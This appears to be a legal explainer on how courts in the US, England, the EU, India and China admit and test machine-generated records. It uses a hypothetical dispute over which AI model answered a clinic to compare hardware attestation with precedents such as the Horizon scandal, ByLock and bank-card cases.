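In a criminal case, the Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them, even when a hearsay exception applies. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent person's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence in a prosecution, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Only the accused has this right, so if prosecutors charged the supplier's chief engineer with faking the clinic record, any machine records he offered in his own defense would have to meet only the ordinary rules of evidence.

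Suppose the prosecution has genuine attestations showing that model B was running. Under the reasoning in *Washington*, nobody has to testify on behalf of the chip, but the expert who checked the signatures for the trial does have to testify, because her conclusions are her own statements. So does the developer's employee who wrote to prosecutors that a certain hash belongs to model B. If the developer had included the same hash in a list published for its customers a year earlier, that list would probably not be testimonial.

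The Supreme Court most recently dealt with substitute witnesses in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). An analyst who had tested suspected drugs and written notes and a report left the laboratory before trial. A second analyst testified from her papers and gave the same conclusions as his own opinion. Arizona argued that her notes were used only to explain his opinion. The Court disagreed, holding that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

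Lower courts disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard that most courts in a survey of cases read *Smith* to bar an expert from relying on a testimonial report, even if the jury never hears its contents. The committee put off any change to the rule on experts' sources until the Supreme Court settles the question.

An attestation has one advantage over a drug sample. The signature and hashes are still in the file, so a substitute expert can verify them herself and testify to her own work. The second analyst in *Smith* had only a colleague's notes. The substitute would have to account for anything that had changed since the first check, such as an expired certificate. She could not recreate an observation that only her predecessor made, for example that the server's access log looked normal on the day he inspected it.

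Written certificates remain usable in criminal cases, within limits. At the committee's May meeting, Capra stated that every federal appeals court to consider the issue had rejected confrontation challenges to business-record certificates under Rule 902(11) that only authenticate an existing record. A certificate for an attestation could easily do more than authenticate a record. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that sworn laboratory certificates identifying a substance as cocaine were testimonial, so the analysts had to appear. A certificate that "this is the file our server stored" resembles the permitted kind, but one that "verification confirms that model B produced the answer" is close to the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*.

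### When the judge must test reliability

Under Rule 702, a judge may admit expert testimony only after finding it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This test is stricter than the one for authentication.

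The supplier will almost certainly need an expert, because jurors cannot interpret a hash without help. Hashing and digital signatures should pass easily, since engineers have tested them for decades and rely on them every day. The patient's lawyer would do better to attack two other points.

An expert's opinion may rest on insufficient facts if the expert never saw the source code of the program that hashed the weights. Parties have fought for years over access to the source code of breath-test machines, and the same dispute could arise here.

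The other is how far her conclusion goes. The record may support "this server had loaded software that reported model A's hash", and the lawyer can ask the judge to limit her to that statement. "Model A wrote the answer that the clinic received" requires more, including output binding and evidence about any gateway between the server and the clinic.

In a civil case, Rule 703 lets an expert rely on the reference list even if it is inadmissible, as long as experts in her field would reasonably rely on such material. Engineers routinely rely on makers' published fingerprints. The expert normally can't read the list to the jury merely to support her opinion. A supplier that wants the jury to see the list itself still needs a hearsay exception.

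Rule 702 applies less clearly when no expert testifies. A party might offer a machine's output with only a certificate, or through an employee who ran the software but doesn't know how its method works. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States*, a 2021 New York case over food-benefit records, the judge suggested that an algorithm's output would require an expert report but the underlying transaction data would not. Under that view, the signed files in the clinic example could be admitted with a certificate, but the verifier's conclusion that model A was running would require an expert.

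### Proposed Rule 707

On August 15, 2025, the advisory committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment, to close the gap for machine output that does an expert's job without an expert. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same content from a witness would fall under that rule. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

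The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 16, 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, shared the rule's aim but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony.

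The most common complaint was that the draft was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" covered everything from household appliances to mobile phones. The New York City Bar Association pointed out that one piece of software can produce both plain data and inferences, and that the draft did not make clear how to treat such software. Others argued that the problem had not yet arisen, but federal defenders reported that they were already seeing such evidence in criminal cases.

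On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three rewritten versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability, and another required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred the middle course, which has these main features:

- It covers evidence that "is a product of artificial intelligence" and drops both "machine-generated" and the exemption for simple instruments.
- It writes out the reliability requirements in full, where the earlier draft referred to Rule 702.
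- The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The other side must get reasonable notice.
- Facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps, fall outside it.

The committee did not send this version out for comment. It decided to hear first from technologists and trial lawyers, at a session that would also cover a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging that generative AI had fabricated an item would need evidence for the allegation. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, even if it came with a certificate. A patient could use such a rule to challenge the supplier's verification report as an AI-made fake, but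 not to claim that somebody stole the signing key, because forging a record with a stolen key doesn't require generative AI.

The Justice Department opposed both drafts as unready or unnecessary. Its representative told the committee that judges could already demand experts where needed. Professor Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that under current law a judge could admit a machine's analysis through an ordinary witness with no reliability check, which she called untenable.

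The committee's meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to an official notice reposted by Govly (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants' interests, asked the committee to consider issues beyond admissibility. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

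Searches up to early December 2026 found no published account of the Boston discussion. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the meeting, says the "machine-generated" proposal did not survive public comment and that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project amid worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Even if the project revives, a rule could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

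### Whether an attestation would fall under Rule 707

The 2025 text probably covered attestations, because a machine generates them and a witness who testified that the hashes proved which model ran would need specialized knowledge. A security chip whose key is backed by five certificates is also hard to describe as a simple scientific instrument.

The 2026 text supports the opposite conclusion. The chip follows a fixed procedure that always gives the same hash for the same input, and it makes no predictions. Furman explained that the new wording was meant to exclude faxes, emails and cellphone extractions. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from the patterns an AI tool finds in that copy, and Roth made the same distinction. Under that distinction, the signed files belong with the plain copy because they report the state of a machine.

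The supplier has the better argument on the attestation itself, although a patient's lawyer could answer with the draft's own definition. It covers any machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes a verifier, which has an objective that people set and decides whether a machine passes. In some designs that decision releases the key that unlocks the model. But the literal reading also includes a thermostat, and the committee had just rewritten the rule to avoid complaints of that kind. The draft note also describes AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from data, which is a poor description of checking whether two strings of digits match.

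The result could change if the supplier used AI at a later step. For example, it might lack a receipt for the patient's message and use a classifier to infer from the wording of other answers that model A had probably written them. Rule 707 would cover the classifier's conclusion because AI would be doing an expert's work. The rule would also apply if an AI tool read thousands of attestations and reported that none showed model B.

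An AI model produced the label "routine", but the patient argues that the label was wrong and that the clinic relied on it, so does not offer it as true. If the supplier offered the label as evidence that the symptoms were mild, Rule 707 would apply to that use. The supplier would have to show that the model was reliable, perhaps through validation studies, and the attestation would help prove that the model studied was the one that produced the label.

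If Rule 707 does not cover attestations, they would not have to pass its reliability check. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* warns that the narrower wording lets ordinary digital evidence come in through a lay witness without that check, and gives this as a reason to keep Rule 901(b)(9) for now. For the clinic record, Rule 901(b)(9)'s accuracy requirement, which scholars consider misplaced, may be the only test the signed files must pass before the jury sees them.

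Rule 707 would apply only to evidence offered without an expert, and a well-funded supplier would bring an expert anyway. Whether the rule covers the record matters more to a patient who finds an attestation for model B among the supplier's files and can't afford an expert to explain it. If the rule covered the attestation, the patient would ordinarily need an expert before the jury could see it. If it didn't, a certificate might be enough to get the attestation admitted, but the patient would still need some way to connect the hash to model B.

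## Getting the record admitted elsewhere: presumptions, seals and certificates

An American supplier has to offer at least some evidence that its record is accurate before a jury can see it. If the patient sued in London, the judge would assume that the supplier's server had worked properly unless the patient gave reasons to doubt it. Where courts admit most documents, the most important rules govern what a court may assume about an electronic record and who has to disprove it. England, the European Union, India and China each have different rules on this, none written with AI servers in mind.

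### England's presumption that the computer worked

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time, an idea judges extended from older machines such as traffic lights and speedometers. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a party can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the computer evidence must then prove that the software was working correctly.

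Parliament once imposed the opposite rule in criminal trials. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless the party offering it showed two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
- The computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

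The test was easier to pass than it looks. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a store detective could vouch for a shop's till records without being a computer expert, because she knew how the tills worked.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed dropping section 69 in a 1995 consultation paper (Christie, 2023, *The Law Commission and section 69*). In its 1997 final report, the Commission found that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and predicted that a presumption of proper functioning would work fairly. Prosecutors and the Post Office had both asked for the repeal. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* quotes a later analysis that concluded the Commission had "misunderstood, or misrepresented" its main sources, all of whom wanted courts to focus on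 whether the evidence was reliable. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the common-law presumption took its place in 2000.

The patient's claim would be heard in a civil court, and civil courts admit evidence even more readily. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 makes hearsay admissible and leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give it. A company can use a certificate signed by one of its officers to prove that a document is part of its business records. The supplier could therefore submit its signed receipt, its reference list and its ordinary log with very little effort.

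The presumption applies equally to the unsigned log and the signed receipt, so a supplier has little reason to pay for attestation until someone casts doubt on the log. It also does not establish that the log names the right model, because a computer that works properly will still report an outdated label if nobody changed it after a switch to model B.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make good any shortfall between the cash they held and the total Horizon showed. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. One fault came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. The screen failed to clear after a clerk recorded a cash transfer, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded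 one £8,000 transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), it offered Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing and relied on the presumption that the computer was right. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of the system's data before her 2010 trial, but she was tried without it and went to prison.

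Alan Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office in the High Court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so on many occasions. The version in use until 2010 was far from robust, he found, and its successor's reliability was questionable for years afterwards. Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems it had reason to know about. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

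Section 69, had it still been in force, might not have saved Misra, because a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at her trial, and such testimony could have satisfied the old test. The presumption harmed her by requiring her to raise evidence of a fault first, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records she would have needed to do so. The patient would be in a similar position, since the supplier holds the server's settings, its access logs and the source code of the program that hashed the weights. In a civil case she could ask the judge to order disclosure, but she would have to know roughly what to ask for.

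Attestation would have helped the subpostmasters only a little. A matching fingerprint would have shown that a branch was running the approved version of Horizon, but that version contained the faults. If the approved software also included the tool for remote changes, the fingerprint would have matched whether or not anyone had used the tool.

### The unfinished English reform

The Ministry of Justice ran its call for evidence from January to April 2025. It proposed to limit any new rule to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The rule would not cover evidence that a device merely captures, and the ministry gave the examples of text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports extracted from phones. It wanted a narrow rule because computer evidence now appears in so many cases, from complex fraud to driving offences,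 as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. In its press release, the Ministry of Justice (2025) warned that a badly planned change could "delay or derail" prosecutions.

It is unclear whether the ministry would treat an attestation as evidence generated by software. A chip that produces a hash resembles a breathalyser that produces a reading, and the ministry would leave breathalysers out. But a verifier that compares the hash with a list and reports a match looks more like software generating evidence.

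Those who responded disagreed more about the remedy than about the fault:

- PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated. PROBabLE Futures also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution.
- The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, argued for reversing the presumption and accrediting software professionals.
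- CILEX's *Use of Evidence Generated by Software in Criminal Proceedings* (2025), the response from the professional body for legal executives, favored leaving some kinds of material out of the definition and certifying evidence with a signed statement of truth.
- Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, drew attention to a joint submission by Alistair Kelman and James Christie. They proposed a very short amendment to the law, which would pay for itself according to Kelman's *Recommendations to government*.

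A separate draft, Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, lists factors for a court to consider, including assessments by regulators and compliance with industry standards. That approach would suit the clinic's supplier best, because an expert could check a server against the specifications already published for attestation.

The government has not answered, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course". Peers had tried to force the issue in February 2026 with an amendment to bring back section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, who moved it, withdrew it after the minister hinted at a compromise, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). When the Lords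 returned to the subject in March, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament.

The compromise was a change to court procedure. On May 1, 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The draft does not change the presumption. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect on October 5 but did not amend the part on hearsay, where the new rule would go.

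One of those existing conditions, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is directly relevant to the clinic record. If the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, a criminal court cannot admit the statement unless someone proves that the information was accurate. A prosecutor who offered a receipt reading "model B" would have to prove that whoever linked the name to the fingerprint did so correctly. The peers also asked whether civil procedure would follow, but so far it has not, so the patient's lawyers would still face the old presumption.

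### Seals and timestamps in the European Union

Under EU law, the strength of the presumption depends on who signed the record and with what equipment. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which governs electronic identification and trust services, defines an electronic seal as data attached to other data to show where that data came from and that nobody has altered it. Companies use seals where individuals use signatures. A court may not reject a seal merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" seal carries a presumption, under Article 35, that the sealed data is intact and came from the company named in the seal.

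Article 41 likewise creates a presumption that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data bound to them is intact. The regulation does not specify how much evidence overturns either presumption, so national courts decide.

A chip's signature on an attestation would not be a qualified seal, for three reasons:

- A qualified seal needs a certificate from a qualified trust service provider, a firm that a national authority supervises and includes on a public list. Nvidia, AMD and Intel certify their chips' keys under their own root keys, outside that system.
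- The certificate has to name the company that creates the seal, whereas a chip's certificate identifies a piece of hardware.
- The seal has to come from a device that an approved body has certified for making seals. Security testing of an AI chip for other purposes does not count.

A German or French court could still consider the attestation, because eIDAS also bars courts from refusing an electronic document just because it is electronic. Without a presumption, the supplier would have to persuade the court that the signature is good, probably through an expert.

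The supplier could get that help by adding its own seal. Suppose its system puts the company's qualified seal on every receipt within seconds and obtains a qualified timestamp from an outside provider. The court must then presume that the receipt came from the supplier, that nobody has altered it since, and that it existed on the night in question. This addresses the patient's suspicions that an employee edited the receipt after the complaint or wrote it weeks later. It does not show which model ran. The same presumptions would apply to a false receipt that the supplier sealed promptly, because they concern the data's origin, integrity and date, not whether its content is true. The chip's attestation is evidence of which model ran, so the supplier would want both.

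Under a 2024 amendment, courts must presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the right order. Such a ledger is a sequence of records kept by a supervised provider. If the supplier's receipts went into one, the supplier could not remove the receipt for the patient's message without being noticed.

### India's certificate with a hash

Indian law requires paperwork in every case. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence act passed in 2023 and in force since July 2024, makes an electronic record admissible if it meets conditions close to the old English ones. The computer must have been in regular use for the activity in question, people must have entered information of the kind in the record in the ordinary course, and the computer must have been working properly or any fault must not have affected the record. India borrowed these conditions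 from an English civil statute in 2000, the year the repeal of section 69 took effect in England.

The party offering the record must submit a certificate with it. Someone in charge of the computer or of the relevant activity signs one part, and an expert signs the other. Both parts follow a printed form with fields for the record's hash and the algorithm that produced it. The older law required one signature and no hash. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), decided under that law, the Supreme Court held that the certificate is compulsory for a copy, but not when the party brings the original device to court. It added that a party who cannot get a certificate from whoever controls the computer can ask the judge to order one.

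For the clinic's supplier, that means a certificate from the engineer who runs the servers, a second signature from an expert, and a hash of the receipt file. This hash is separate from the fingerprint of model A inside the receipt, though a judge could easily confuse the two. If the engineer computes the hash a year after the patient's message, it can't show whether the file changed in the meantime, whereas the chip's signature dates from the night of the message. The form also accepts MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have built different files that share a hash under each of these older algorithms, so the supplier should use SHA-256.

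Finding an expert to sign the certificate may be the harder part. The court papers in *Pune Bar Association v Union of India* (2026) describe two kinds of expert under section 39 of the act. One is a person with special skill in a field. The other, for computer data, is the Examiner of Electronic Evidence, an office that the government assigns under its information technology law. If only an examiner could sign the certificate, private parties would depend on a few mostly government laboratories.

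Cost also limits who can use the hash. LiveLaw's *Madhya Pradesh's New E-Sakshya Rules Solve Custody, Not Proof* criticizes the state's rules on digital evidence because an accused person who doubts a record must pay for the examination, with no waiver for the poor. It argues that a hash protects only people who can recalculate it and compare. Recalculating a receipt's hash takes seconds on a laptop, but checking the model's fingerprint is harder for a patient who has neither the weights nor a reference value she can trust.

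### Blockchain storage in Chinese courts

Chinese courts examine whether the technology that preserved a record works, whereas EU law looks to the status of the provider. Special internet courts have heard disputes online in Hangzhou since 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou since 2018. In June 2018 the Hangzhou court decided a copyright claim in which the claimant had paid a service to capture the defendant's web page automatically and record its hash on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single participant can easily rewrite. The court accepted the evidence after checking that the service was independent of the claimant, its method of capturing pages was reliable, and the hash of the file in court matched the one on the blockchain.

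The Supreme People's Court made this approach a rule that September. Internet courts must accept electronic data as authentic if the party can prove that it is through electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, hash checks, blockchains or similar tamper-proofing methods. A chip's signature could qualify directly, because the rule has no requirement about who certified it. The judge still considers the surrounding facts, including whether the hardware and software that produced the data were secure and whether it is clear who created the data and when.

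More detailed rules for online litigation followed in August 2021. If a technical check shows that data matches its record on the chain, the court may find that nobody has altered it since it went on, unless the other side has evidence strong enough to overturn that finding. When the other side gives reasons for doubting the storage, the court considers:

- whether the platform complies with state rules on blockchain storage services
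- whether the party offering the data has ties to the platform and used technical means to interfere with the collection or storage
- whether the platform's systems meet national or industry standards for security and reliability
- whether the storage process followed technical requirements on matters such as encryption and data transmission

A separate article covers data that was false before it went on the chain. If the opponent offers evidence or reasons to suspect this, the court can require the party relying on the record to explain where the data came from and how it was generated and stored. If that party cannot do so and has nothing else to corroborate the data, it cannot rely on the record.

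The clinic record suits this scheme unusually well. A hash recorded on an independent blockchain that night would protect the receipt from later editing. The patient's lawyer would then argue that the receipt was false from the start, and the supplier could answer with the attestation as evidence of how the machine generated the data. If the supplier ran the blockchain itself, it would face questions about its ties to the platform, much as it would if it were its own verifier.

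The contract between the clinic and its supplier could also have settled part of this. Under the Supreme People's Court's civil evidence rules, revised in 2019, a court may accept electronic data as authentic if the parties preserved or transmitted it in a way they had agreed, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The clinic and its supplier could have agreed that every answer would come with a signed receipt and that both would keep a copy. The patient did not sign that contract, so she could fairly object to being held to it.

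### Convictions on data the defense could not test

Each of these systems lets the other side challenge the record, but a challenge may require access to material that the record's owner holds. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (September 2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a criminal trial in which the defendant lacked that access. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted large numbers of people of belonging to a terrorist organization because they had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The courts sentenced Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, to more than six years in prison, relying decisively on data that Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained from the app's server.

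His lawyers never received the raw data. He asked to examine it, but the Turkish courts did not answer his request (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They also did not address how the agency had kept the data intact during the months before it gave it to the judicial authorities in December 2016.

The European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to 1 that Yüksel Yalçınkaya had not had a fair trial, according to its press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). It also found, by 11 votes to 6, that convicting him breached the ban on punishment without law, mainly because the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime. The judgment, *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), does not apply stricter or looser standards to electronic evidence as such, but it requires national courts to subject questions about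 the evidence's integrity to "the most searching scrutiny" when the defense cannot examine it directly. The judges did not find that the data was false, and they accepted that there can be good reasons to withhold raw data. They found the trial unfair because the Turkish courts gave no reasons for withholding the data and provided no safeguards to compensate.

About 8,500 similar applications were pending at the time of the ruling, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, according to Strasbourg Observers. Courthouse News reported in *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) that the court applied the ruling to 239 more convictions in 2025. Lawyers in other countries have drawn on it for cases based on evidence from encrypted phone networks that police had infiltrated. The German defense lawyer Christian Lödden told Computer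 Weekly that his side had received only spreadsheets of alleged chat messages, not the raw data needed to check them.

If prosecutors in a European country charged the supplier's engineer with faking the clinic record, a verifier's report reading "passed" or "failed" would be equivalent to those spreadsheets. The attestation itself is much closer to raw data, because the defense could verify it again, which Yalçınkaya's lawyers could not do with the ByLock data. The ruling also limits how far an English criminal court could rely on its presumption, since the United Kingdom remains a party to the human rights convention. A prosecutor who relied on the presumption while refusing the defense access to the system would invite the same objection.

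Even with the signed files, the developer of model A might refuse to release the weights or the server's source code, claiming they are trade secrets. A judge could appoint an independent expert to recompute the fingerprint in private, read the code and answer questions from both sides. A court that denied access without giving reasons or providing an alternative would repeat the Turkish courts' mistake.

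## When the other side disputes the device: bank cards, breath tests and DNA software

Yalçınkaya's lawyers never saw the raw data behind his conviction, but other litigants have had the data and doubted the device that produced it. The closest precedent for an attestation is the chip on a bank card, which uses a secret key in its hardware to authenticate each transaction. The bank that relies on the card's record also runs the system that checks it, much as the clinic's supplier runs the server.

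### The cryptogram that the bank destroyed

Nottingham County Court considered a disputed record of cash withdrawals in *Job v Halifax* (2009). The bank had recorded eight withdrawals totalling £2,100 from Alain Job's account over eight days in early 2006. Job said that his card had never left his possession and that he had told nobody his PIN. The bank refused a refund, so he sued.

When a customer puts a chip card into a cash machine, the chip uses a key unique to that card to compute a short code called a cryptogram. The bank checks the cryptogram and replies with one of its own. The chip then checks the reply and issues a final code. The machine sends the PIN separately, encrypted, for the bank to verify.

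The first cryptogram would have shown that a chip had taken part in each withdrawal. With the card's key, an expert could also have confirmed that the chip was Job's. But the bank destroyed the cryptograms after 180 days, although Job had already complained. It had also destroyed his card, so an expert could not compare the chip's count of its transactions with his bank statements. The bank could not produce the key either, because its systems work the key out from master keys during each transaction and do not store it.

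The only remaining evidence was a printout from the bank's log. Ian Brown, a cryptography consultant at the bank, told the judge that certain entries meant the bank had validated the chip. Cash machines in 2006 could still fall back on the card's magnetic stripe, which is much less secure, but Brown said a stripe withdrawal would have left a different printout. Job's side could not test that explanation because the bank gave Job's expert no access to the system that wrote the entries.

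That expert was Steven Murdoch, a Cambridge security researcher who, with Ross Anderson, later proposed design principles for payment systems that produce better evidence. He listed five ways the log could show a chip withdrawal that neither Job nor anyone connected with him had made. Each has a counterpart in the clinic's case.

| Murdoch's explanation for the bank's log | Counterpart for the supplier's record |
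|---|---|
| A design error lets someone extract the card's key | A flaw in the chip exposes its signing key |
| The factory makes several copies of the same card | Two chips share a signing key |
| The bank's software reports a successful chip check that did not succeed | The supplier's software reports a successful verification that did not succeed |
| A criminal learns card keys from the firm that programs the cards | A criminal learns signing keys from the chip's manufacturer |
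| A criminal takes over the bank's authorization server and overrides a failed check | A criminal takes over the verifier and overrides a failed check |

David Baker of APACS, the banks' trade association, testified that the industry had issued more than 300 million chip cards and knew of no such breach. He expected a real breach to affect many customers, not only Job. Job's barrister, Stephen Mason, replied that this was only a statement of the bank's ignorance. Murdoch argued that the rarity of such failures across all transactions did not settle a case in which the customer already disputed the record. The court had to compare the possible explanations for these particular withdrawals. The judge thought Job's side was avoiding that comparison.

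The judge ruled for the bank. He held that it did not have to prove every step and that he could infer from the absence of known attacks that the log was right. He also relied on the fact that the withdrawals came from two machines near Job's home that Job had used before, and that they had stopped before Job reported them, although no machine had rejected the card. The judge found that Job had made the withdrawals, authorized them or been grossly negligent with his card and PIN, but he did not decide which.

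He added that his decision set no precedent and warned that, in a case without such helpful circumstances, another court might hold a bank's failure to keep the original evidence against it. He also cautioned against assuming that a computer works properly.

A supplier that discarded the signed attestation and kept only a log line reading "passed" would be in the same position as the bank, but with even less excuse. The patient's expert could have checked the attestation herself, whereas checking a card's cryptogram requires access to the bank's secret keys.

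### The right card in the wrong hands

Even a perfect record of the card does not identify the person who used it. In November 2008 someone took £23,915.76 from the account of Shojibur Rahman, a London bus driver, including £14,420 spent on a Rolex watch. Barclays' records showed that the user had the genuine card and entered the correct PIN at the first attempt. The bank concluded that Rahman had at least been careless with his PIN. Years later its investigators noticed that the case resembled a known fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the bank and sends a courier for the victim's card.

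In *Rahman v Barclays* (2012), a courier firm's computer showed a collection from Rahman's address and a delivery at 10:17 one morning. Seventeen minutes later, someone used his card to withdraw £300. Rahman denied handing anything over, but the judge believed the firm's record because nobody at the firm had a reason to lie. She found that a fraudster had tricked him and that he had not taken reasonable care.

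Rahman also had a record from outside the bank, his telephone bill. Barclays had no trace of the call he said he had made to report the fraud, but the bill listed a call of nearly 39 minutes to the bank's lost-card line. The judge ordered Barclays to refund the £6,230.28 that the fraudster took after that call, plus interest.

The judge also favored the bank on another gap in the evidence. Most of the money had come from Rahman's savings account by telephone transfer, and Barclays could not say whether the caller had spoken to an employee or used the keypad. She assumed that the bank had verified the caller's identity, since banks routinely do. The appeal judge upheld her decision in 2013. He reasoned that Rahman's lies had left her with no honest account of what Rahman had told the fraudster, so she could infer that the necessary information had come from him.

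The rules have since become somewhat stricter for banks. Under UK payment regulations in force since November 2009, a bank's record of a card's use is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorized the payment. The judge held that this rule came too late to apply to Rahman. The 2017 regulations that replaced the earlier ones contain the same rule.

In practice, adjudicators still rely heavily on the chip. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, considered the case of a customer who disputed £5,600 of withdrawals in early 2025. The ombudsman was satisfied that the card was genuine because the bank's records showed that the machines had read its chip. The records did not show that anyone had entered the PIN, but she inferred it because UK cash machines do not pay out without one. She dismissed cloning because people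 generally think the chip cannot be copied, and because the service had seen no case in which cloning was a likely explanation.

To decide who had used the card, the ombudsman relied on the customer's account. The customer said that she had always had the card and that nobody else knew the PIN. The ombudsman could not rule out that someone close to the customer had repeatedly taken the card and put it back. But the customer had not explained how that could have happened, so the bank did not have to refund her.

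The same ombudsman reasoned similarly in a 2025 Financial Ombudsman Service decision about a couple who disputed roughly £3,000 of contactless payments, which need no PIN. One of their cards was used for an undisputed cash withdrawal at 1:45 p.m. and a disputed payment at 5:34 p.m. the same day. The bank could not name the shops that took the disputed payments. The ombudsman reasoned that a stranger would be unlikely to make small payments near the couple's home for months with both of their cards.

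A court could use a similar approach to decide whether the answer the clinic received came from the attested server. It would accept the attestation as proof about the server, then look at circumstances such as response times, invoices and whether the supplier had a motive to use a cheaper model. However, a card customer knows where her card was, but the patient knows nothing about the server. Only the supplier could provide an alternative explanation, so it would be unfair to count the patient's lack of one against her.

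### Opening the breath-test machine

None of the bank customers saw the code of the system they doubted, but drivers in New Jersey did, after a dispute that ended with the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). Twenty people charged with drunk driving in one county challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. A court could convict a driver on its result without any other evidence of drunkenness.

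The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence. Draeger, which makes the machine, refused to disclose the source code and declined King's invitation to join the case, even though he proposed an order to keep the code confidential. King decided that he could draw an adverse inference about the machine's reliability, but he went ahead with the evidence he had. This was largely black-box tests, in which experts give the machine samples with a known alcohol content and check its readings. After four months of hearings, he found the machine generally reliable and recommended changes.

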